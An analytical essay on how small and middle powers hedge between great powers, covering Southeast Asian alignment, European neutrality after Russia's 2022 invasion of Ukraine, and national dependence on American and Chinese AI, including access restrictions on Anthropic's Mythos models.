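Singapore has much closer military ties with the United States than with China. According to Haacke, it built facilities for American aircraft carriers at its own expense in the 1990s, and since December 2015 it has hosted American P-8 aircraft that can track Chinese submarines. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's historical claims in the South China Sea, and Singapore's prime minister said that respect for such rulings was vital to a small country. Later that year Hong Kong held nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home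 from training in Taiwan, but Singapore did not end the training.

Haacke concludes that Singapore is balancing against China, although every earlier study he compared had classed it as hedging. His evidence on alignment is convincing, because Singapore gives Chinese forces nothing like the access it gives American forces. His evidence on arms is weaker, because Singapore began building up its forces decades before China was a naval power, with its immediate neighbours in mind. Singapore also has no treaty obliging it to join an American war, so Beijing still has something to gain by keeping it out of one. Singapore leans towards the United States in military matters and hedges in most others.

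Vietnam has stayed further from both powers. In 2014 China moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam claims, and ships from the two countries rammed each other for weeks. Vietnam condemned China but kept talking to it and did not seek an alliance. Some Vietnamese officials then complained that their policy of "Three No's" (no alliances, no foreign bases and no siding with one country against another) limited the country's options.

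Vietnam's 2019 defence white paper added a fourth "no" to the country's defence policy, a pledge not to use or threaten force. It also said that if another country threatens Vietnam's sovereignty, Vietnam may strengthen its defence ties with any power it chooses. The document never calls China a threat, but this condition signals to Beijing that Vietnam will stay out of an American alliance as long as China does not put too much pressure on it. In 2023 Vietnam raised its relations with the United States to the same formal level as those with China, and three months later it agreed to closer cooperation with China.

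Lim and Cooper do not count Vietnam as hedging, because it moved closer to Washington as its disputes with China worsened. By that reasoning, a state could never adjust to a growing danger and still count as hedging. Kuik's reading fits better, since Vietnam still refuses to say what it would do in a war between the two powers.

### What Southeast Asians told ISEAS

Every year, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, surveys people in a position to influence policy in Southeast Asia. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 2,008 people from all 11 ASEAN countries, surveyed online between 5 January and 20 February 2026. About 43 per cent worked in business and 21 per cent in government, and most of the rest came from universities, think tanks, civil society and the media. The regional average gives every country equal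 weight, whatever its population.

In 2026, 52.0 per cent of respondents said ASEAN should choose China if it had to align with one of the two powers, and 48.0 per cent said the United States.

| Survey | Ahead | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United States | 22 |
| 2024 | China | 1 |
| 2025 | United States | 4.6 |
| 2026 | China | 4 |

The 2023 figure comes from International Intrigue's *The State of Southeast Asia*. The sharp change in 2024 may partly reflect who answered, because ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute's *The State of Southeast Asia* (2024) notes that the survey tightened its eligibility rules that year. The 2026 average includes Timor-Leste for the first time, but without it China would still lead, by 51.4 to 48.6. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about two points, and this sample was not random, so the result is best read as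 close to a tie.

The differences between countries are much larger. In Indonesia, 80 per cent chose China, but only 23 per cent did in the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States and frequent clashes with Chinese ships. Support for China rose in one year from 47 to 66 per cent in Singapore and from 27 to 41 per cent in Vietnam, though neither country changed its alignment that much. The answers probably reflect unease about Washington, since 52 per cent of all respondents named American leadership under President Trump among their main geopolitical concerns.

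Although respondents chose China, more of them trusted the United States (44 per cent) than China (40 per cent), and 66 per cent trusted Japan. Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* reports that more people still worry about China's growing influence than welcome it. Only 6 per cent thought ASEAN had to choose a side, while 55 per cent wanted it to become more united and resilient.

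### When hedging fails

In *Hedging in Post-Pandemic Asia* (The Asan Forum), Kuik argues that an all-out war between the United States and China would leave small states no room to hedge. If the two fought over Taiwan, Singapore would have to decide whether to let American aircraft keep flying missions from its territory. China would see permission as taking sides, and the United States would probably see refusal the same way.

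In the earlier example, suppose hedging is worth only 10 in such a crisis, because the state has no firm ally and has disappointed both powers. If the chance of a crisis is one in six, the average value of hedging falls from 70 to 60, which is no better than picking a side at random. A growing danger of war can therefore make hedging a mistake even for a state that has no idea who would win. *After Hedging* (He and Feng, 2023) finds that hedging has already become harder as the rivalry has grown.

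Hedging can also make both powers suspicious. Haacke and Ciorciari warn that other governments may read deliberate ambiguity as disloyalty or weakness. By 2025, Vietnam's trade with each power had given the other a reason to distrust it. That year the United States threatened Vietnam with a 46 per cent tariff, then settled on 20 per cent, with a higher rate for goods it believed Chinese firms were sending through Vietnam to avoid American tariffs.

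A state can also gradually lose the ability to hedge by depending too much on one power. Laos owes about half of its foreign public debt to China, and in 2021 it gave a majority Chinese-owned company a 25-year concession to run its high-voltage electricity network. 9DASHLINE's *Structural trends could force swing states to choose sides* already places Laos and Cambodia in China's camp, although the ISEAS respondents in Laos split almost evenly and 61 per cent of those in Cambodia chose the United States. But a government that cannot repay its main creditor may have to follow that creditor's wishes, whatever its officials and business leaders prefer.

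### Carney's speech at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged countries like his own to reduce their dependence on great powers. President Trump was then pressing Denmark, a NATO ally, to give up Greenland, and threatening allies with tariffs. Trump had also said repeatedly that Canada should become an American state.

Carney began with the Athenian line from the Melian dialogue and denied that it was a law of nature. According to Global News' *Read the full transcript of Carney’s speech to World Economic Forum*, he said that countries tend to go along with a stronger power, hoping "that compliance will buy safety", but that it will not.

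Carney then turned to Havel's greengrocer, who puts up a sign with a slogan he doesn't believe. In Havel's example, the communist system survives because every shopkeeper does the same. Carney compared this slogan to the "rules-based international order", which Canada and others had praised while knowing that the strongest countries ignored the rules when it suited them. He told governments and companies to take their signs down.

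Carney advised building strength at home, trading with more partners and forming different coalitions for different problems, such as defending Ukraine, buying critical minerals and developing AI. Canada had signed 12 trade and security deals in six months and had just agreed new partnerships with China and Qatar. He argued that middle powers that negotiate alone with a great power end up competing to be the most accommodating. The Baltic governments had weakened one another in much the same way in 1939.

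Unlike most leaders, Carney spoke openly of hedging and buying insurance. He proposed making Canada harder to coerce, but as an ally rather than a neutral state, and he reaffirmed its commitment to NATO. His proposal meets only part of Kuik's definition of hedging.

Trump replied the next day that Canada lives because of the United States. Within a week he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China. The threat exposed a practical weakness in Carney's plan, because the United States bought about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports in 2024 and Canada will remain vulnerable during the years it takes to find other customers.

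Carney could also be accused of inconsistency. He asked countries to judge allies and rivals by the same standards, but presented the partnership with China as an achievement without mentioning that China had detained two Canadians for nearly three years and restricted Canadian farm exports.

His claim that compliance does not bring safety is too sweeping. Estonia's experience supports it, but Finland met many Soviet demands after 1944 and kept its elections and its army. The comparison with the greengrocer also has limits. The regime Havel described needed people to keep up the pretence, whereas American power over Canada comes from a huge market and armed forces, which frank speech does not reduce.

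A large coalition could reduce that power by giving its members other markets and suppliers, but each member would be tempted to make its own deal. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, Britain, Japan, the European Union and Vietnam all negotiated separately with Washington.

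## Neutrality after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Ukraine was non-aligned under its own law when Russian troops seized Crimea in February 2014. Russia invaded the rest of the country eight years later, and Finland and Sweden responded by giving up non-alignment and joining NATO. Austria, Ireland, Moldova and Switzerland stayed neutral. In the peace talks of late 2026, Russia renewed demands that would permanently keep Ukraine out of NATO.

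### Ukraine without allies

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads, and in return Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it, but they did not promise to defend it. If Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, they had to seek help for it from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. For any other breach, the memorandum required only consultations.

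In 2008 NATO announced that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, but set no date. In 2010 Ukraine's new president, Viktor Yanukovych, had parliament pass a law that ruled out joining any military alliance. Ukraine was not neutral in the strict sense, because it had leased Russia a naval base at Sevastopol, in Crimea, and that year it extended the lease to 2042. The agreements allowed up to 25,000 Russian military personnel on the peninsula, the same ceiling that Estonia accepted in 1939.

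Protests drove Yanukovych from office in February 2014, after he refused to sign a trade and political agreement with the European Union. Within a week Russian soldiers, some of them from the Sevastopol base, took control of Crimea. Ukraine asked for the consultations that the memorandum required, but Russia refused to take part. President Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. On 18 March Ukraine's new prime minister said that joining NATO was not on the agenda, and Russia annexed Crimea the same day.

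Ukraine's parliament repealed the law on non-alignment in December 2014, and in 2019 it wrote the goal of NATO membership into the constitution. Supporters of membership argued that Ukraine had tried staying out of alliances and had lost territory anyway. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 2014 that NATO had never withdrawn its 2008 promise of membership, so Moscow had good reason to think that a pro-Western government would revive the plan to join. He proposed making Ukraine a neutral buffer, as Austria was during the Cold War.

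Mearsheimer is right that Moscow could take little assurance from a law that parliament could repeal by a simple majority. But Russia used force before it sought a firmer promise. When it proposed an internationally backed neutrality in mid-March, its troops already held Crimea, and it wanted other governments to accept the loss of the peninsula as part of the deal.

The seizure is weaker evidence about armed neutrality. Ukraine's acting defence minister said that month that only about 6,000 of its 41,000 ground troops were ready for combat. Ukraine had no army that could inflict heavy losses on an attacker and no protector obliged to act, and it was already hosting Russian forces.

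### Proposals to make Ukraine another Finland

Two former American national security advisers recommended the Finnish model for Ukraine in early 2014. Zbigniew Brzezinski wanted Ukraine to trade freely with both Russia and the European Union but join no alliance that Moscow considered hostile. Henry Kissinger suggested that Ukraine cooperate with the West in most fields while avoiding institutional hostility towards Russia. President Macron reportedly mentioned the same idea in the weeks before the 2022 invasion.

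Many Finns and Ukrainians objected, partly because of what accommodation had done to Finnish politics and speech. A stronger objection is that Stalin settled with Finland after the Finnish army had stopped the Soviet one and he had given up trying to annex the country, whereas Ukraine was being asked to accept limits on its policy while Russia held part of its territory and was backing an armed revolt in its east.

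Putin's view of Ukraine further weakened the comparison. In an essay of July 2021 he called Russians and Ukrainians one people and argued that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. A neighbour that believes this objects to Ukraine making its own choices at all, so a promise to stay out of NATO will not satisfy it. Kissinger changed his mind in January 2023, saying that neutrality no longer made sense for Ukraine and that NATO membership would be an appropriate outcome of the war.

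### Why Finland and Sweden joined NATO

Finland and Sweden stopped calling themselves neutral after the Cold War. Both joined the European Union in 1995 and trained with NATO, but neither had an ally with a clear duty to fight for it.

Finnish governments also kept what they called the NATO option. They stated in official defence reports that Finland could apply for membership if circumstances changed, and the armed forces bought equipment that worked with NATO's. Finland's restraint therefore depended on Russia not giving it a reason to join, much as Vietnam later made its own restraint conditional in its 2019 white paper.

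In December 2021 Russia published two draft treaties that would have closed NATO to new members. According to *Putin's Ukraine peace plan* (Averre, 2026), Moscow also wanted the alliance to pull its deployments in eastern Europe back to their May 1997 positions. Closing NATO to new members would have removed Finland's option to join, on which its policy depended. President Sauli Niinistö answered in his New Year speech that Finland's freedom of choice included applying to NATO. But Prime Minister Sanna Marin said in January that an application during her term was very unlikely.

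Public opinion then changed faster than the politicians did. The first figures below come from a Finnish government advisory board and the rest from the broadcaster Yle, so small differences between the two sources mean little.

| Poll in Finland | For joining NATO (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | 24 | 51 |
| 23–25 February 2022 | 53 | 28 |
| March 2022 | 62 | 16 |
| May 2022 | 76 | 12 |

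Russia invaded Ukraine on the second day of the February poll. Finns could see that Western governments sent Ukraine weapons but ruled out sending troops because it was not a NATO member. They could also see that Russia was willing to start a large war that seemed reckless to most outsiders, which made it harder to rely on Moscow's good sense.

Swedish opinion moved less, from 42 per cent in favour of joining NATO in January to 51 per cent in early March, according to the polling company Demoskop. Sweden's governing Social Democrats had opposed membership for decades, and on 8 March Prime Minister Magdalena Andersson said that applying would destabilise the region. The party reversed its position on 15 May. Finland's decision was a major reason, since Sweden would otherwise have been the only Nordic country outside the alliance and could not have planned its defence jointly with Finland in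 the same way.

### The months between application and membership

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022, after Finland's parliament approved its application by 188 votes to 8. Every existing member had to ratify their accession. Turkey objected, mainly because it accused both countries of sheltering Kurdish militants, and Hungary also delayed ratification. Finland became a member on 4 April 2023, 321 days after applying, and Sweden on 7 March 2024, after 659 days.

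NATO's promise of collective defence covers only members, so applying gave Russia a reason to attack Finland and Sweden before the protection began, which is the commitment problem that Powell describes. The two countries tried to cover the gap with temporary promises. Britain signed declarations with both on 11 May, under which each side would help the other if attacked, possibly by military means. Denmark, Iceland and Norway promised to help by all necessary means.

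Russia cut off electricity and gas to Finland but did not attack. The temporary promises of protection may have helped, but Russia had also sent many of the troops it normally kept near Finland to Ukraine. Another applicant might not have such lucky timing. In 2008 NATO promised Georgia and Ukraine membership without a date or any interim protection, and Russia invaded Georgia four months later. The Georgian war had several other causes, including two breakaway regions, but a promise of membership without a date warns a hostile neighbour without protecting the candidate.

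In November 2026 the German tabloid *Bild* reported that Russian representatives had demanded at informal talks on Ukraine that Finland leave NATO, according to Meduza's *Russia demands Finland leave NATO, Bild reports* (2026). Moscow denied it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also said that the claim should not be taken seriously and that Finland would stay in NATO for as long as the alliance exists, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Helsinki agree on one thing* (2026).

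### The countries that stayed neutral

Austria kept its 1955 constitutional law on neutrality. It applies the European Union's sanctions against Russia, which amendments to its constitution allow, but it has not sent Ukraine weapons. In 2023 it signed up to a European plan to buy air defences jointly, and critics at home asked whether this was compatible with neutrality. Large majorities of Austrians want to stay neutral. They can do so at little risk, because all of Austria's neighbours except Switzerland and Liechtenstein are NATO members.

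Ireland's neutrality is mostly a matter of policy, though its constitution bars it from joining a common EU defence. The main legal limit is the "triple lock", which requires a government decision, a vote in the lower house of parliament and United Nations authorisation to send more than twelve armed soldiers on a mission overseas. In March 2025 the government published a draft law that would drop the UN requirement and raise the threshold to fifty. Ministers argued that the UN requirement lets Russia or any other permanent member of the Security Council veto an Irish peacekeeping mission. Opponents feared that without it Ireland would drift into other countries' wars.

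Changing the rule would not oblige Ireland to defend anyone, so it could remain legally neutral. Ireland's bigger weakness is that it can hardly police its own territory. It has no combat jets, and British fighters reportedly intercept Russian aircraft near its airspace under an arrangement that neither government has confirmed.

Moldova, between Romania and Ukraine, adopted a constitution in 1994 that declares permanent neutrality and bans foreign troops, but roughly 1,500 Russian soldiers remain in Transnistria, a breakaway strip along the Ukrainian border. Russia promised in 1999 to withdraw its forces by the end of 2002 but never finished. In April 2022 a Russian general said that control of southern Ukraine would open another route to Transnistria. Russian troops did not get that far, so Moldova's safety has probably depended more on the Ukrainian army than on constitutional neutrality.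 Moldova applied to join the European Union in March 2022 but has not applied to NATO. Most Moldovans still prefer neutrality, and a government that gave it up would risk a confrontation over the Russian garrison before it had any allies.

### Swiss sanctions and the vote of September 2026

In the first days of the invasion, the Swiss government said only that it would stop Russians from using Switzerland to get round other countries' sanctions. On 28 February 2022, under pressure from abroad, it adopted the European Union's sanctions. The Hague conventions do not cover freezing a belligerent's bank accounts, so the sanctions did not breach the law of neutrality. Switzerland was stricter about arms, and cited equal treatment of belligerents when it refused to let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

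The sanctions damaged Switzerland's standing in Moscow as a neutral state. In August 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests there, saying it was no longer neutral. Supporters of stricter neutrality made the same complaint at home. They argued that the country had moved too close to the European Union and NATO, according to Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026). Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) notes that a group called Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party collected the signatures for a constitutional amendment.

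The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* explains what the amendment would have required:

- Switzerland's neutrality would be "perpetual and armed".
- The country could not join a military alliance, or cooperate with one, unless it was under attack or an attack was imminent.
- It could not take part in wars between other countries or impose sanctions on them, apart from UN sanctions and measures to stop evasion.
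- It would have to use its neutrality to act as a mediator.

Despite its exception for UN sanctions, the amendment would have prevented Switzerland from ever joining sanctions against Russia, China or the United States over a war, because each can veto Security Council sanctions against itself. In effect, the amendment would have returned Switzerland to its position in the first days of the invasion.

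The limit on cooperation mattered as much for defence, because a Swiss government that expected an attack in a few years could not have trained with NATO until the danger was imminent. Belgium had accepted much the same handicap in 1939.

On 27 September 2026, 70.1 per cent of Swiss voters and every canton rejected the amendment to tighten constitutional neutrality. Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said the result was "not a vote against neutrality" and that Switzerland would remain neutral. According to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026), he said the government could keep deciding on sanctions case by case and working with partners where this made the country safer, but would not join an alliance.

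His reading fits the campaign. New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026) describes a public that widely supports neutrality but disagrees about what it entails. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* argues that voters accepted neutrality as something the government can adapt, and also distrusted the motives of the amendment's backers, whom opponents called pro-Russian. The vote therefore gives the government wide freedom but does not define its limits. However, a neutral country that decides case by case is harder for other countries to predict.

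### The Istanbul drafts of 2022

Russian and Ukrainian negotiators began talks four days after the invasion. At a meeting in Istanbul on 29 March 2022, Ukraine offered to become permanently neutral, with no nuclear weapons, foreign bases or foreign troops. It would be free to join the European Union. In exchange, it wanted security guarantees from states including Russia, the United States, Britain, France and China. If anyone attacked Ukraine, the guarantors would consult for at most three days and then help it, with armed force if necessary.

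The two sides exchanged drafts until mid-April, and *The New York Times* later published some of them. The table shows where they still disagreed on 15 April.

| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| When guarantors would act | Only after all of them agreed | Each could act after consultations |
| Ukrainian armed forces | 85,000 people | 250,000 people |
| Tanks | 342 | 800 |
| Maximum range of missiles | 40 km | 280 km |

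The disagreement about the guarantee was the most serious, because Russia was both a guarantor and the most likely attacker. Russia's proposed wording would have let it invade again and then legally block the other guarantors from helping. The political scientist Samuel Charap and the historian Sergey Radchenko, who studied the drafts in *The Talks That Could Have Ended the War in Ukraine* (2024), point out that this clause would have made the guarantee worthless to Ukraine. Belgium's guarantee, if read as collective, and the commission in Laos had the same weakness.

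Russia's limits on the army would have made the problem worse, because a neutral Ukraine with such a weak army would have been a more tempting target than before. Suppose, using the earlier model's invented numbers, that neutrality lowers the value of the territory from 100 to 80, while a smaller army lowers the attacker's losses from 50 to 25. With other states' reactions still at 20, the net gain from seizing the territory rises from 30 to 35.

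Ukraine's negotiators had not agreed even their own version with the Western guarantors, who would have had to promise to fight Russia for Ukraine, which they were refusing to do at the time. That promise would also have been stronger than NATO's, under which each member takes "such action as it deems necessary". Charap and Radchenko do not blame the failure of the talks on any single cause. Russia's retreat from Kyiv made Ukrainians more hopeful of winning, and the discovery of murdered civilians in the suburb of Bucha made a deal harder to defend. But the veto alone was reason enough for Ukraine to refuse the Russian text.

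### Peace proposals up to December 2026

Russia's terms became harsher as the war went on. Averre describes a memorandum of June 2025 in which Russia demanded permanent neutrality, no foreign troops, strict limits on Ukraine's forces and recognition of its annexations. A 28-point American plan of November 2025 would have required Ukraine to rule out NATO membership in its constitution and limit its forces to 600,000. After talks with Ukraine and European governments, a revised version raised the limit to 800,000 and offered a guarantee modelled on NATO's.

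In October 2026 the United States made another attempt to broker peace. *The Economist* reported that the new plan would give Ukraine European Union membership and an investment programme if it dropped its bid to join NATO. Meduza's *US peace plan would offer Ukraine EU membership* (2026) adds that the plan included a demilitarised zone in the part of the Donetsk region that Russia had not captured, and that even Ukrainian officials knew only its outlines.

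EU membership would bring some protection, because the EU's treaty obliges members to aid any member that is attacked. But Finland and Sweden were already covered by that clause when they applied to join NATO in 2022, which suggests they thought it was not enough without the support of American forces.

Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November without a breakthrough. Putin then told American envoys that the dividing line had to be Russia's "state border", which Moscow draws around all of four Ukrainian regions, including land its army does not hold. A Russian deputy foreign minister said Russia had returned to the ideas of the December 2021 drafts. According to Averre, another official suggested separate non-aggression pacts with individual NATO countries, though such a pact did not protect Finland from Soviet invasion in 1939.

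On 13 November President Volodymyr Zelensky refused to write neutrality into Ukraine's constitution. He also said the Americans had, for the first time, asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the Donbas, the eastern region that includes Donetsk, if it could join NATO. *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off* (Percival, 2026) notes that this was a question, not an offer, and that President Trump had ruled out membership in August 2025. Any of NATO's 32 members could also block Ukraine's membership. According to *Mesaj direct către Putin* (Demian, 2026), Zelensky said he would ask Ukrainians to approve any agreement.

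One of the October and November ideas would have Ukraine give up on joining NATO, and the other would have it give up land to join. They make sense together only if Washington was still finding out which loss Ukraine would mind less. *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that on 2 December the Americans and Europeans had not yet shared their joint proposals with Russia. Two days later they met Ukrainian officials online to discuss postwar guarantees. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that no date had been set for the next round with Russia, and that Britain and France accused Moscow of stalling.

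### Whether only an alliance is safe

Many people in Finland, Sweden and Ukraine concluded from the invasion that only an alliance can protect a small state from Russia. Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, but no NATO member, not even the three Baltic states, which it could reach easily. This is good evidence that membership deters Russia, though it comes from a period when Russia had other targets and members had little reason to doubt American help. President Trump gave members a reason to doubt that help in 2026, when he put pressure on Denmark over Greenland.

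Russia has not attacked Austria, Ireland or Switzerland, and it did not attack Finland or Sweden in the decades before they joined NATO. This record does not fit the claim that only alliance membership protects small states. But geography explains much of it. A Russian army would have to cross NATO countries to reach Austria or Switzerland, so they get some of the alliance's protection without belonging to it. Finland is the better example because, before it joined, it had a long border with Russia, a large trained reserve and no allies.

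A rival view is that neutrality fails only where a neighbour rejects the state's right to exist independently. Ukraine fits this view well, because Putin denies that Ukrainians are a separate people and Russia annexed land that has nothing to do with keeping NATO out. If that denial is what drives him, no form of neutrality would have satisfied him for long. Firm neutrality might have prevented the war if he was mainly worried about NATO, but then it is hard to explain why he took Crimea from a non-aligned state and later claimed four more regions.

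However, neutrality also fails when a neighbour needs a neutral state's territory for a war with someone else, as happened in Belgium in 1914 and in Laos. Ukraine has a long coast and lies between Russia and four NATO members, so it might be in danger even from a Russian government that accepted its independence.

The rival view is also of little use to a government that has to decide. In the spring of 2022, Finland could not know what Putin would want from it in ten years. NATO was willing to admit it, and Russia was too busy in Ukraine to stop it from joining, but the Russian army would not stay there forever. Ukraine has not had that choice. As long as NATO will not admit it, its safety depends mostly on the size of its army and on whether other countries keep supplying it, so a promise of neutrality that limited either would leave it worse off than having no agreement on its status.

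## Living with American and Chinese dominance in AI, 2025 and 2026

American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable AI models, so most of the world now depends on these two countries for advanced AI. Even Germany and Japan are in the position of small states in this field. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term "middle powers" for countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still try to influence how AI develops. Dozens of governments have published strategies for "sovereign AI", which means being able to develop and use AI in line with national interests.

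### Who can cut off whom

American control over AI is strongest in chips. Most advanced AI runs on processors designed by the American company Nvidia, and Washington decides which countries may buy them. In 2025 it required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). American rules also cover some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology.

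But the United States needs foreign suppliers too. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's designs, and South Korean companies lead in the fast memory used with those chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and it restricted exports of several in 2025.

A government has more control over a data centre on its own soil because it can inspect the building or refuse it electricity, but it still cannot replace the chips inside. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export controls.

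Many countries rent computing from American cloud companies instead, and most EU members depend on them heavily. The American government could make these companies refuse certain customers or uses. The CLOUD Act, an American law, also gives the government a way to get data that the companies store abroad, as Liu (2026) points out in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Foreign customers can threaten to leave, but leaving becomes harder as their data and staff skills become tied to one provider.

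Frontier models, the most capable ones, are the easiest to withdraw. Customers usually use them over the internet without holding a copy, so the developer can close an account at any time, and its government can order it to. Open-weight models are safer in this respect because anyone can download their trained parameters, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

Governments can shut out skilled people as well. In June 2026, an American order barred foreign employees of the AI company Anthropic from using two of the company's models. Middle powers more often lose researchers through foreign takeovers of their companies. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain. A government can block such a takeover, but it cannot easily stop researchers from taking jobs in California.

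### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave only a group of technology and cybersecurity firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model. The programme, called Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely and wanted to strengthen defences.

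Foreigners gained access gradually and by invitation. In mid-April Anthropic planned to admit British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Japan's three largest banks were next in line in May, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*. On 2 June the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It did not name them, but Capital Brief, citing the *Financial Times*, listed these recipients:

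- **English-speaking allies:** Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.
- **Continental Europe:** Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.
- **Asia:** India, Japan and South Korea.
- **International bodies:** NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.
- **Companies:** Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom from South Korea, and the American firm Okta.

Most of the new participants supply critical infrastructure, so in many of these countries the recipient was probably a company rather than the government. Neither Singapore nor the United Arab Emirates appears on the list, though it may be incomplete.

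On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, for the public. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

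Washington let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Foreign partners had to wait longer. ENISA had received its invitation around the start of June, but the European Commission confirmed on 1 July that the agency still had no access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, as The New Indian Express reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

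A foreign organisation therefore needed permission from both the company and the American government. A country's alliance with the United States seems to have helped its organisations get Anthropic's permission, but it did not protect them from the order.

### Four approaches for middle powers

The Chatham House paper appeared in February 2026, before these events. It describes four approaches and concludes that none guarantees full sovereignty.

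| Approach | Example | What it gained | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, home of ASML | A product that every maker of the most advanced chips needs | Some sales to China, which it restricted under American pressure |
| Align with one superpower | The United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American data-centre project Stargate | Advanced American models and a very large data centre | The aim of full technological independence |
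| Share sovereignty | France, through the EU | Joint supercomputers and a bigger market to bargain with | Sole control over AI rules and some foreign policy |
| Hedge among suppliers | Singapore | The ability to switch between models | Money and staff time to support several systems |

Specialising protects a country only while the product is hard to copy. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years. That could bring in a lot of money, but a customer could replace a packaging plant much more easily than it could replace ASML.

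A country that aligns with one superpower depends on that power staying willing and able to provide access to AI. The United Arab Emirates could negotiate good terms because it had capital and energy to offer, but a poorer country probably could not. Chatham House advises governments to get the conditions for suspending access in writing. This may discourage a sudden cut-off, but a great power may still break a written promise if it wants to badly enough, as Germany did when it invaded neutral Belgium in 1914.

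The EU has the most developed arrangements for sharing sovereignty, but it has not matched them with money. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, with up to 10 billion euros of public funding. It hopes investors will add 20 billion. The total, about $35 billion, is 5 per cent of what five American companies expect to spend in 2026 alone. Member states also compete to host the centres. Sharing sovereignty also means accepting decisions they dislike. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains, but the EU joined in June.

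Singapore hedges with open-weight models. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, adapts them to Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. It built versions on two American models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. Neither Washington nor Beijing can take back the copies Singapore already has. But all the versions run mainly on Nvidia chips, so an American chip ban would affect the Qwen version as much as the others.

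Chatham House also counts Japan as hedging, but Japan mostly combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese suppliers. That makes it less dependent on the United States without adding ties to China, so Japan is not hedging between rival powers the way most Southeast Asian states are.

Kazakhstan has gone further than Singapore by joining both Pax Silica and an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that Pax Silica members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter. The wording could also cover projects unrelated to China, such as one between Europe and Japan.

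### Open-weight models as a fallback

A country that loses access to closed models can fall back on open-weight ones, though these are some months behind. According to Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), the gap was roughly half a year in July 2025. It has since shrunk on at least one measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

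A delay of a few months hardly matters for translation or office work, but it matters more in cyber defence. In their first eight weeks with Mythos Preview, the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. A company relying on a model six months older would have found fewer in its own code, although it benefits when others repair software it also uses.

The gap also varies widely between tasks. When Anthropic investigated the technique behind the June order, it found that much weaker models, including the older Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. A foreign user with a Chinese model would have been no worse off for that task.

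Downloading a model is cheap, but running it for millions of people takes chips, electricity and engineers. If a country waits until it is cut off to acquire them, the delay will be much longer than the gap between the models.

### Whether to pick a side, pool resources or buy

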